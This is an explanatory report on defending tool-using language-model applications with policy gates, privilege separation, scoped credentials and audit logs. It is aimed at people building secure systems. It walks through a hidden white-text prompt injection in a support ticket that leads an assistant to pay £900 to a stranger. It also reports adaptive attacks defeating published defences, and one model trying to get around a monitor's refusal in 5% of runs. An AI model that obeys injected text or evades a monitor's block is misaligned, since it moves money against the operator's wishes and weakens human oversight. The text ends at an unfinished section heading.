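# Privilege separation and audit logging in applications that let a language model take actions

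## What are privilege separation and audit logging in an application that lets a language model act?

A language model takes in and produces text. Many applications now include software that treats part of a model's output as requests, so that the model can in effect look up an order, send an email or pay out money. An action here is anything the application does outside the model, including reading a record or moving money. Privilege separation and audit logging are two controls on such applications, and both are older than language models. Privilege separation means splitting a program so that the part exposed to hostile input cannot itself perform sensitive actions. An audit log is a lasting record of requests, decisions and outcomes that an operator keeps so that other people can check what happened.

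### The tool-call loop

To have an email sent, a model produces a tool call, which is a structured request with an operation name and arguments, and the application carries it out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs its own code with the arguments from the call, then sends the result back to the model in a second request. The model then returns either a final answer or more tool calls, which repeat the cycle.

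Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, write the same loop as an algorithm. The host program (the ordinary software around the model) keeps one list of messages, which begins with the operator's instructions and the user's request. On each round, the host passes the whole list to the model, appends the model's response, runs any tool call in it and appends the result. This matters for security because when a tool fetches a customer's letter, the letter goes into the same list as the operator's instructions, and the model receives both as text.

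Developers can control the form of a tool call quite tightly. For example, OpenAI's strict mode keeps calls to the format the developer has declared, so a field for an amount holds a number. It does not check whether the customer is owed that amount.

### A support assistant and a £900 refund

For example, a shop might use a model to help with customer tickets. The assistant has four tools: read ticket, look up order, issue refund and send email. The refund tool takes an amount and an account to pay. The host program holds the shop's credentials for the payment service and the mail server, and they never appear in the model's input.

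A ticket arrives about a late parcel. It also contains a request, written below the complaint in white text on a white background, for a £900 refund to a stranger's account. Staff who open the ticket on a screen see only the complaint, but the model receives all the text, whatever its colour. With the plain loop, the following can then happen.

1. A staff member asks the assistant to deal with the ticket, and the model outputs a read-ticket call.
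2. The host fetches the ticket and appends its full text to the message list, hidden paragraph included.
3. The model outputs an issue-refund call for £900, with the stranger's account as the destination.
4. The host finds the call well formed and runs it with the shop's credentials.
5. The payment service recognises the credentials and pays. The confirmation goes into the message list, and the model drafts a polite email about the parcel.

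Nobody broke into anything, and every component worked as built. A model might well ignore the hidden paragraph, but this host pays whenever one follows it.

The hidden paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text that someone places in a model's input, often inside a document or message, and that makes the model follow that person's instructions. Prompt injections can also appear in places other than tickets. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview.

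Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can accept commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's conclusion that it is "very possible that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The NCSC would prefer that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

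### The confused deputy

That phrase goes back to Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code into a form the machine could run, was in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there and, since it did, let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

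Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. Making the compiler refuse to write to any file in SYSX would block users who had good reason to write there, and making it refuse only the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. He concludes that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

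The shop's assistant fits this closely. Whoever wrote the hidden paragraph has no right to the shop's money, but the host program does, and the payment service checks only the host's credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which the assistant acts on untrusted content with the authority of the person it is working for.

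Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would hand the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no rights over the billing file would have no token for it. OpenAI's guide suggests something similar, though to reduce the model's work and not as a defence. If the application already knows which order is at issue, the developer should leave the order number out of the tool's arguments and let code supply it. The shop could also drop the account field, so that refunds always return to the card that paid for the order in the open ticket. The model would then be unable to request a payment to a stranger, but it could still request a refund that isn't owed, which would go to whoever wrote the ticket.

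The model is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect. The user at Tymshare controlled a single argument, a file name, while any sentence in a model's input can affect which calls the model makes and any argument of those calls.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Designers of these applications draw on principles from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Nobody at the time knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so the paper lists eight rules of thumb that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

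Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions the task needs. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries needs no refund tool. If the shop wants the assistant to issue refunds, the credential it uses should not also give access to payroll. Saltzer and Schroeder say the main reason for the rule is that it limits damage. Their second reason, which is relevant to auditing, is that investigators have fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse of a permission.

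Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, with no way to bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. A shop whose assistant issues refunds would have to check each refund, including its amount and destination account, at the moment of the request. Establishing each morning that the assistant "may issue refunds" would not be enough. Surapani and colleagues center their review on the moment of the request and argue that authorization belongs there, not in a broad credential that the operator grants at start-up.

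(One of the other rules, confusingly, has the name "separation of privilege". It means requiring two keys to open one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, and is a different idea from privilege separation.)

### The OpenSSH precedent

Least privilege is hard to apply to programs that need dangerous permissions to do their job. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) presents a solution for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network. An OpenSSH server has to check passwords, sign messages with the machine's secret key and open terminals. On Unix systems, those tasks require superuser rights, which amount to control of the whole machine. In the original design, the process that held those rights also interpreted any data that arrived from the internet, so one programming error in that code could give a stranger the same control.

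Provos and colleagues split the process in two. An unprivileged process handles all the network data. Until someone has logged in, it runs under an otherwise unused account, with an empty directory in place of the file system. It sends a request to a second process, the monitor, for anything that needs special rights. The monitor checks the request against a table of those permitted at that stage of the login, some of them only once. If the request is permitted, the monitor carries it out and returns the result. Otherwise, the monitor terminates.

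Much of the protection comes from limiting which requests the unprivileged process can make. The process can request a signature, but no request returns the signing key. It can also submit a password, and the response shows only whether the password was right.

After the split, about 68% of the code, counting outside libraries, ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues inferred that two thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra rights. This back-of-the-envelope estimate, as they call it, assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Their review of five serious flaws in OpenSSH and its libraries is stronger evidence. Some of these flaws came to light only after they had built the new design, and they concluded that the split contains all five. It slowed a login with compression only slightly, from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. Privilege separation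 is now mandatory in OpenSSH.

The protection is limited because the unprivileged process takes on a user's rights once that user has logged in, so an attacker who controls the process can do whatever the user can. Attackers can also target the monitor's interface, so the monitor accepts few requests and checks them strictly.

### What carries over to language models

In the shop, the model should have the same role as the unprivileged process in OpenSSH. It reads text from strangers, so it should hold no credentials. Pirch and colleagues make a similar comparison with operating systems, in which the model corresponds to an untrusted user, the tools to the fixed set of requests that programs can make of the system, and the host program to the kernel, the core that grants or refuses those requests.

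The tool-call loop already provides part of this arrangement, because the model can only request actions. But the plain loop runs each call without checking it, whereas OpenSSH's monitor validates a request before serving it. To get privilege separation, the shop has to add a policy gate, which is ordinary software outside the model that allows a tool call, denies it or refers it to a person. The shop also has to keep the credentials in an executor, a component that performs only the calls the gate has allowed.

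Developers do not reliably implement privilege separation. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. OpenSSH had much the same fault before its developers split the process. The four agents are general-purpose assistants with broad access to a user's files and accounts, so the result is weak evidence of how common the fault is in a shop's four-tool assistant.

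The parallel is weaker when we compare how the exposed parts normally behave. OpenSSH's unprivileged process runs fixed code, and the login protocol determines which requests it makes and when, so the monitor can check requests against a short table and stop if one doesn't match. To take control of that process, an attacker needs a programming error, which programmers can find and fix. A model chooses its actions from the text it reads, so the hidden paragraph can work without a bug. The resulting request looks legitimate because issue refund is on the list of tools, and on another day the shop might really owe somebody £900. OpenSSH's monitor can check a password by looking it up, but whether a refund is due depends on the order, the shop's rules and sometimes the customer's own explanation, which is untrusted text.

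Privilege separation therefore protects the shop less than it protected OpenSSH. It limits the harm to whatever the gate permits, and a gate that allows anything under £1,000 would allow the payment to the stranger. Some designs try to limit the harm further by using two models, one that chooses actions without reading untrusted text and another that reads the text but cannot act.

### Why the gate and the log need each other

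Each time the gate allows or denies a tool call, the application can write a decision record containing the request, the decision and the rule behind it. For the ticket above, the record might read "issue refund, £900; denied; account does not match the order". If a request goes ahead, the application adds the outcome. These records are the core of the audit log. Without a gate, the shop could still log requests and payments, but it would have no decisions to record, and a reader would struggle to tell a refund the shop meant to pay from one that a deceptive ticket caused.

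Even a good log is unlikely to be an adequate replacement for the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder called this approach "compromise recording" and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can break into but not without leaving damage for the owner to find. They doubted that it would work well for computers, where a clever intruder can undo the damage and alter the records. In the shop's case, the £900 may also be gone by the time anyone reads the log.

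The gate also depends on the log. Complete mediation requires every path to the payment service to pass through the gate, and nobody can confirm that by studying the gate alone. Suppose a developer wrote a bulk refund script with its own copy of the payment key, and a colleague later connected it to the assistant. The gate's records would look normal because those refunds never reached it. An auditor who compared the payment service's list of refunds with the decision records would find refunds with no matching decision. Identifiers make this comparison easier. Each tool call in OpenAI's system carries one, which the application returns with the result, and an operator can attach the same identifier to the decision and the payment.

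An entry also has to name whoever was responsible for the request. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and call it the unit of accountability. If every refund goes out under one shop-wide credential, the shop appears in the payment service's records each time, and an investigator needs the application's own log to connect a refund with a ticket or a member of staff. Surapani and colleagues ask that every consequential action be traceable to a human principal, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They report that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions from end to end.

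## Why not let the model decide which actions are safe?

A policy gate is extra software that the shop has to write and maintain. It would be simpler to keep the plain loop and rely on the model to refuse bad requests. The model already reads the ticket, and a good one will often detect that a hidden demand for £900 is unrelated to a late parcel.

### How developers make a model refuse

The easiest method is to put instructions in the prompt. The shop could tell the model that tickets are customer text and that it should never take instructions from them. Researchers have refined this idea with spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it.

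Developers can also train a model to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that automatically attacks OpenAI's other models to find weaknesses before their release. OpenAI used this approach to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

Another option is a second model that reads the input or the proposed action and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one called Auto-review in Codex, the company's coding tool. When the main model tries to run certain commands outside its sandbox (the operating-system limits on what it can reach), the second model assesses whether each one is safe and can block it.

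### Why the model's judgment is hard to rely on

Each of these methods leaves the decision with a language model. A warning about tickets reaches the model as text, just as the tickets do, so whoever writes a ticket can try to argue against the warning. A filter has a similar weakness because it has to read hostile text to judge it.

The decision can also vary between runs. Applications usually let a model choose its words partly at random, so the same ticket could produce a refusal on one run and a refund on another. OpenAI tested how models behave just after Auto-review has refused a command and told them not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. Someone who checked ten runs at random would miss a fault that appears in 5% of runs about 60% of the time. A gate with a fixed refund limit returns the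 same result for the same tool call every time.

The third problem is that an average failure rate is a poor predictor of how often a determined attacker will succeed. Suppose the model wrongly pays out on one in 1,000 hostile tickets in a test. The shop could use that rate to estimate its losses if customers wrote such tickets by accident, but an attacker will look for a ticket that works and can then send it again.

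### Published defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, meaning that almost no attempts achieved the forbidden effect as the test defined it. Developers typically test such defences against fixed lists of known attacks, or against generic automated attacks that use little computing power.

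Nasr and colleagues instead tested the defences against attackers that had plenty of computing power and revised their attempts in response to the results. Some attackers were programs, and others were people in an online contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two prompting defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from 2% to 96%. They beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

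The team also tested defences that depend on a secret. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with a different request, which the attacker isn't supposed to know, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program had no knowledge of the defence and 95% when it did. In a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

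The team used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates don't rank the defences against each other. Some of the 12 were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to misuse the model. The team also tested whether anyone could break the defences, not how much that would cost, and a thief after £900 might give up sooner than the team did. Still, if attacks on a defence could succeed 1% of the time when drawn from a fixed list and more than 95% of the time when the attacker adapts, the original tests were clearly poor evidence of security.

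Nasr and colleagues still see a use for filters, because they are easy to deploy and they stop unsophisticated attacks. Training on a larger collection of attacks is not a reliable fix. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

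### Rates for 2026 models

Developers now publish much lower rates of successful attacks for their newest models. Many of the figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests and builds benchmarks from the attacks people submit. In a contest it designed with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack, according to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*.

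The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmarks. The July figures are from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The September figures are from OpenAI's card for Astra. The December figures are from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

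| Model | Anthropic's card, July 2026 | OpenAI's card, September 2026 | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | – | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | – | – | 94.3% |

Figures from different columns can't be reliably compared. GPT-5.6 Sol has different rates in two columns, probably because the sets of attacks differed, so the table doesn't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. It does show large improvements within each company's line of models, and that the choice of model matters a lot. A shop that picked Nemotron would be relying on a model that attackers almost always fool within 15 attempts.

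These benchmarks replay attacks that people wrote in earlier contests. For Astra, the contests ran no later than April 2026, months before its release, so the 8.5% doesn't measure what someone could achieve by adapting attacks to Astra. OpenAI's test gives Astra a much lower rate, 0.21% per query. But that test uses GPT-Red, the same approach OpenAI used to train the model, so it's weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

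A live contest is a better guide to attackers who can adapt. In one from November 2026, reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. These rates are only a rough guide to prompt injection, because Gray Swan doesn't describe the attacks as prompt injections only.

Injection success rates also depend on what the model is doing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful injections against the newer Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. None of these tests covered a refund desk, so the shop would need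 to test its own assistant.

### One hundred attempts at 1%

Even a low attack success rate can add up over repeated attempts. Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that figure as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

Suppose that each hostile ticket has a 1% chance of producing a refund, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each ticket fails with probability 0.99, so 100 tickets all fail with probability 0.99^100, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

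1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

If a better model cuts the rate to 0.1%, an attacker who sends 100 tickets has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 1,000 tickets brings the chance back to 63%, and submitting that many through a web form takes little effort.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate for each would give about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

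The gap probably exists because the average mixes easy and hard scenarios. In an extreme case, one scenario in 100 always breaks and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is then 1%, but an attacker who tries a randomly chosen scenario 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding, because repetition doesn't help. Slight variations of one failed attack help little for much the same reason.

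Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure may have a much better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Attackers can also practise on other models, since 15% to 50% of attacks carry over between models, according to Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*. The first hostile ticket the shop receives may be the attacker's five-hundredth attempt. The 63% figure illustrates how small risks accumulate, and the true chance for a given shop could be well above or below it.

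### What better models contribute

A low attack success rate is still useful. If the model ignores 99 hostile tickets out of 100, the gate handles one bad request instead of 100. Staff have fewer doubtful refunds to review, and a mistake in the gate's rules is less likely to cost money.

Models can also judge meaning, which fixed rules do badly. A gate can check the order, the card and the amount, but it can't easily detect that the customer is complaining about a parcel from a different shop. A model reading the ticket might identify the mistake, and nobody could write a rule for every such case.

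Instructions also help. After OpenAI gave Astra a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, unauthorized transactions in its deliberately difficult workplace tests fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

Anthropic's Boris Cherny makes a stronger claim, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. He says that Opus 5's training, together with injection detectors and a feature of Anthropic's coding tool called Auto Mode, brings the attack success rate down to "~0". This may well be true of the attacks Anthropic tried. But it is a developer's claim about its own product, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also started with attack success rates near zero.

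Stricter judgment would also raise the shop's false denial rate, the share of legitimate requests that the controls refuse. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections look like ordinary business text, so a filter can't catch them without flagging more harmless text.

### What each defence can promise

Prompts, training and filters can lower the success rate of attacks similar to those in the tests, but they can't limit what happens when an attack succeeds. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call these defences heuristic and doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend building the application so that, once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action.

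A gate provides a narrower but firmer guarantee. If the shop sets a £50 limit, no single refund will exceed it, provided that the gate's code is correct and every refund passes through the gate. This holds however many times an attacker tries, even if the attacker fully controls the model's output. This is why OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, tells developers not to leave access decisions to the model.

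The gate can't guarantee that the customer was owed the £50. The shop can let the model assess whether a refund seems justified and use the gate to limit the cost of the model's mistakes. The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment, since 18 refunds of £50 also come to £900.

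## How does an application put a check between the model's request and the action?

How well a gate protects the shop depends on ordinary engineering choices, such as which facts the gate uses, where it runs and which programs hold the credentials.

### From tool call to payment

With a policy gate and an executor in place, a refund takes six steps.

1. The model outputs a tool call with typed fields, for example issue refund, order 1182, £30, and the account to pay.
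2. The host program validates the form of the call. It rejects a call that names an unknown tool, omits a field or gives a negative amount.
3. The host adds facts that the model did not supply, namely the signed-in staff member and the open ticket, and passes everything to the gate.
4. The gate checks the user, the operation, the target and the arguments. May this member of staff issue refunds? May the assistant use this tool? Does the order belong to the customer who wrote the ticket? Do the amount and account satisfy the shop's rules? The gate then returns allow, ask or deny.
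5. On allow, the executor attaches the payment credential and sends the request. On ask, the request waits for a person. On deny, nothing goes to the payment service.
6. The application records the request, the decision and the outcome, and returns a result to the model.

Surapani and colleagues add that the application should convert arguments to one standard form before checking them. Otherwise, a rule about an email address might fail to match the same address in capital letters.

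The gate should take as few facts as possible from the model. If the refund tool had a field for the order's value, a model following a hostile ticket could enter £900 there, and a £900 refund would pass a rule that compares the refund with the order's value. Surapani and colleagues warn about decisions that rest on attributes "produced by the very model" they are supposed to control. The model should only name the order, and the gate should look up its value, customer and payment card in the shop's own database.

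The executor has to perform exactly the call that the gate checked. If it went back to the model's output for the account number, the number might have changed since the check. The executor also has to avoid paying twice when the payment service's reply gets lost and it retries. Many systems do this by sending the same identifier with both attempts.

### A policy for the support assistant

The shop's policy fits in a small table. The gate denies any call that the table doesn't cover.

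| Tool | Allow | Ask a person | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | The ticket that the staff member has open | – | Any other ticket |
| Look up order | Orders of the customer on that ticket | – | Any other order |
| Issue refund | Up to £50 and no more than the order value, to the card that paid | Over £50 but no more than the order value, to the card that paid | More than the order value, or to any other account |
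| Send email | To the customer's address on the order | – | Any other address |

Suppose the late parcel in the earlier example cost £40. The model reads the hidden paragraph and requests £900 for the stranger's account. The gate looks up the order, finds that the amount is too high and the account is wrong, and denies the call, so the executor never receives it. The model can still draft its email about the parcel, which the gate allows because it goes to the customer on the order.

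A different customer then reports that a £75 order arrived with a broken lamp, and the model requests a £30 refund. The staff member may issue refunds, the order belongs to the customer, £30 is below both the £50 limit and the £75 order total, and the refund goes to the card that paid. The gate allows the call, and the customer gets the money without anyone approving it. A refund for a £900 laptop would have gone to a person for approval.

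The gate denied the £900 without detecting the white text. Surapani and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then email it. The user delegated only the right to read the calendar, so the gate can deny both calls even if nothing identifies the invitation as malicious.

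### Where the gate can sit

Developers can put the gate in several places, and each leaves different ways around it.

| Placement | What the gate can check | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper: code around each tool, inside the host program | The arguments, plus the ticket and user if the host supplies them | A tool that lacks a wrapper; a shell tool that contacts the payment service directly; a bug in the host |
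| Gateway: a server between the application and the services it uses | The operation, target and arguments of each call that goes through it | Tools built into the application; any program with its own key and a network route |
| Separate process: the gate and executor run apart from the code that handles the model's output | The same facts as a wrapper, if the host passes them on | Any program with its own key; a flaw in the gate's own process |

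A tool wrapper is the easiest check to add, and it works whatever the model outputs. But it runs in the same process as code that handles hostile text, so a bug there might let an attacker bypass the check. A developer can also forget to wrap a new tool.

A gateway covers every application that uses it, but it may have little information about the task. In the calendar example, a gateway at the mail service would receive a valid credential and an outside address. Surapani and colleagues point out that it would have to either deny all outside emails or allow this one. The shop's gateway could restrict email to known customers, but it would need the ticket number from the host to limit email to the customer on the open ticket.

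If the gate runs as a separate process, as OpenSSH's privileged code does, an attacker who takes over the code that handles tickets still can't reach the payment key or change the rules. The attacker could still lie about which ticket is open, so it would be safer for the gate to get the ticket number from the staff member's own session.

Surapani and colleagues find that, in general, a check near the model has more information about the task, but a check near the payment service is harder to bypass. They recommend using both. The shop could run its gate as a separate process and, if the payment service offers the option, also configure the service to refuse refunds to any card except the original one. The bulk refund script that bypassed the gate in the earlier example would then go through at least one check.

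New ways to bypass the check can appear even when no one changes the check itself. For instance, an assistant that only reads a calendar becomes more dangerous when someone connects an email tool. Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes a tool's description.

### Shell commands and sandboxes

The gate can easily check the request "issue refund, order 1182, £30" because it only has to compare a few values with a few limits. Many general-purpose assistants instead have a tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command is a small program, so the gate would have to predict what the program does. The command might decode hidden text as it runs, or start a script whose contents don't appear in the command.

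Pirch and colleagues compare this with how operating systems handle files. On Unix-like systems, nearly every read of stored data goes through the "read" system call, so the system can check them all in one place. But an assistant with a shell can read the same file with any of several programs, such as cat, grep or sed. An add-on could even change the list of directories the shell searches for programs, so that a trusted name starts an attacker's program. Pirch and colleagues recommend that file writes, network access and credential use go through narrow interfaces, with a fixed set of tools that add-ons cannot replace.

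A sandbox helps with shell commands because it applies the same limits to every command without needing to interpret it. A shop that wanted its assistant to analyse spreadsheets with short programs could run the programs in a sandbox that contains the spreadsheet but has no credentials or network connection.

The support assistant doesn't need a shell, but a sandbox around the process that reads tickets would still be useful. If that process can connect only to the model provider and the gate, a tool that someone forgot to wrap can't contact the payment service. The sandbox can't replace the gate. As Surapani and colleagues note, it might stop a command that deletes every file, but it can't determine whether a user's task justifies sending an email.

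The sandbox also has to cover every route by which the agent can reach a tool. IronClaw, one of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, runs the tools it calls directly in a restricted environment with access to a single workspace and a list of approved web addresses. It doesn't do this for tools it reaches through a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. NemoClaw avoids most of this problem by putting the whole agent in a sandbox, though its users can still add arbitrary tools.

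### Credentials, and how they should narrow between agents

The executor holds the payment key, so the shop also needs to limit what the key permits in case the executor or the gate fails.

The simplest credential is a fixed secret string, which works for anyone who has it, so a payment service can't distinguish the executor from a thief. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access, is better because its tokens expire and have a stated scope. But the scopes are usually broad. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", which permits email to anyone about anything. The gate has to enforce any narrower limits, such as which recipients are allowed.

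Surapani and colleagues favour issuing credentials just in time. After the gate allows the £30 refund, the executor would obtain a credential for that refund alone. The executor must prove its identity to get this credential. They suggest giving it an initial credential that identifies the program but carries no right to act, because otherwise that first credential would become a master key.

Delegation makes this harder. Suppose the shop adds a refund agent, and the support assistant hands tasks to it. Surapani and colleagues describe how a similar handover could go wrong. A user asks an assistant to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the assistant passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only authorized reading. The finance agent has its own valid credential, so the payment goes through.

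To prevent this, each handover should give the second agent only the permissions it needs for the task, and none that the first agent lacks. For the broken lamp, the assistant could pass on the right to make one refund of up to £30 on order 1182 within the next ten minutes. The refund agent would then be unable to send email or refund other orders, even if it read hostile text.

With some tokens, such as macaroons, the holder can add restrictions before passing the token on but cannot remove any. The service that receives the token must still check those restrictions. If a payment service ignores order numbers, limiting a token to order 1182 does not make it safer.

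Common platforms don't yet narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues compared three configurations, two based on published documentation and one illustrative, and found that none of them did. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, a collaborating agent runs with the permissions of a preset role rather than a subset of those the user delegated. Tokens also expire at a set time rather than when the task ends, so the shop's gate should check that the ticket is still open.

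### Progent: a model writes the rules and software enforces them

Hand-written rules suit an application with four tools, but a general assistant receives tasks that nobody anticipated, and the permissions it needs vary with the task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it.

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow the "issue refund" tool when the order is 1182 and the amount is at most £50. For each call, Progent checks the rules that forbid the tool before the rules that allow it, and blocks the call if no rule applies. When a call is blocked, the model by default receives an error message with the reason and an invitation to try other tools or arguments. A rule can instead end the run or refer the call to the user.

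The language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the assistant has read anything untrusted, so the policy may be too narrow. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first, the only permission the assistant clearly needs is to search for that email. But the list includes posting a summary of recent messages to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to expand. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the policy expanded to cover every instruction the assistant read, it would permit that as well.

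Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing the current policy blocks. Any other change is an expansion, even if it also removes some permissions. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, makes the comparison. In effect, it looks for a call that would pass the new rules but fail the old ones.

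Progent automatically applies rule changes that only narrow the set of permitted calls, and holds changes that expand it for approval. Suppose the current rule allows refunds of up to £50 on order 1182. Lowering the limit to £30 is a narrowing, but lowering the limit and dropping the order number is an expansion, because a £20 refund on another order would now be allowed. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals.

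Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, served as the assistant and also wrote the policies. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. Progent also helped when the assistant was Claude Sonnet 4, which was already fairly resistant, cutting the rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

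These results mostly show that the language model writes good policies. They show little about the solver, because Progent approved every expansion automatically in the main tests, to simulate a careless user. The first policy alone, with no updates, had already cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. In a separate test, a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them might not be too much work.

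*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The objection is fair when approval is automatic. If a person or a fixed rule must approve any loosening, the attacker also has to get past that check, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve the wrong thing. Because the rules themselves can't be persuaded, an attacker who adapts can instead target the model that proposes them or the person who approves them.

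Most of the failures on Agent Security Bench instead occurred because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, so the language model included them in the policy. Hand-written rules brought the failure rate to 0%. The shop knows its four tools in advance, so it would probably do better to write its own policy than to have a model write one for each ticket.

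Progent can run as a library inside the assistant or as a proxy, which resembles a gateway. The proxy requires no changes to the assistant's code, but it can't check tools that are built into the assistant.

### Parallax: a model process that cannot act

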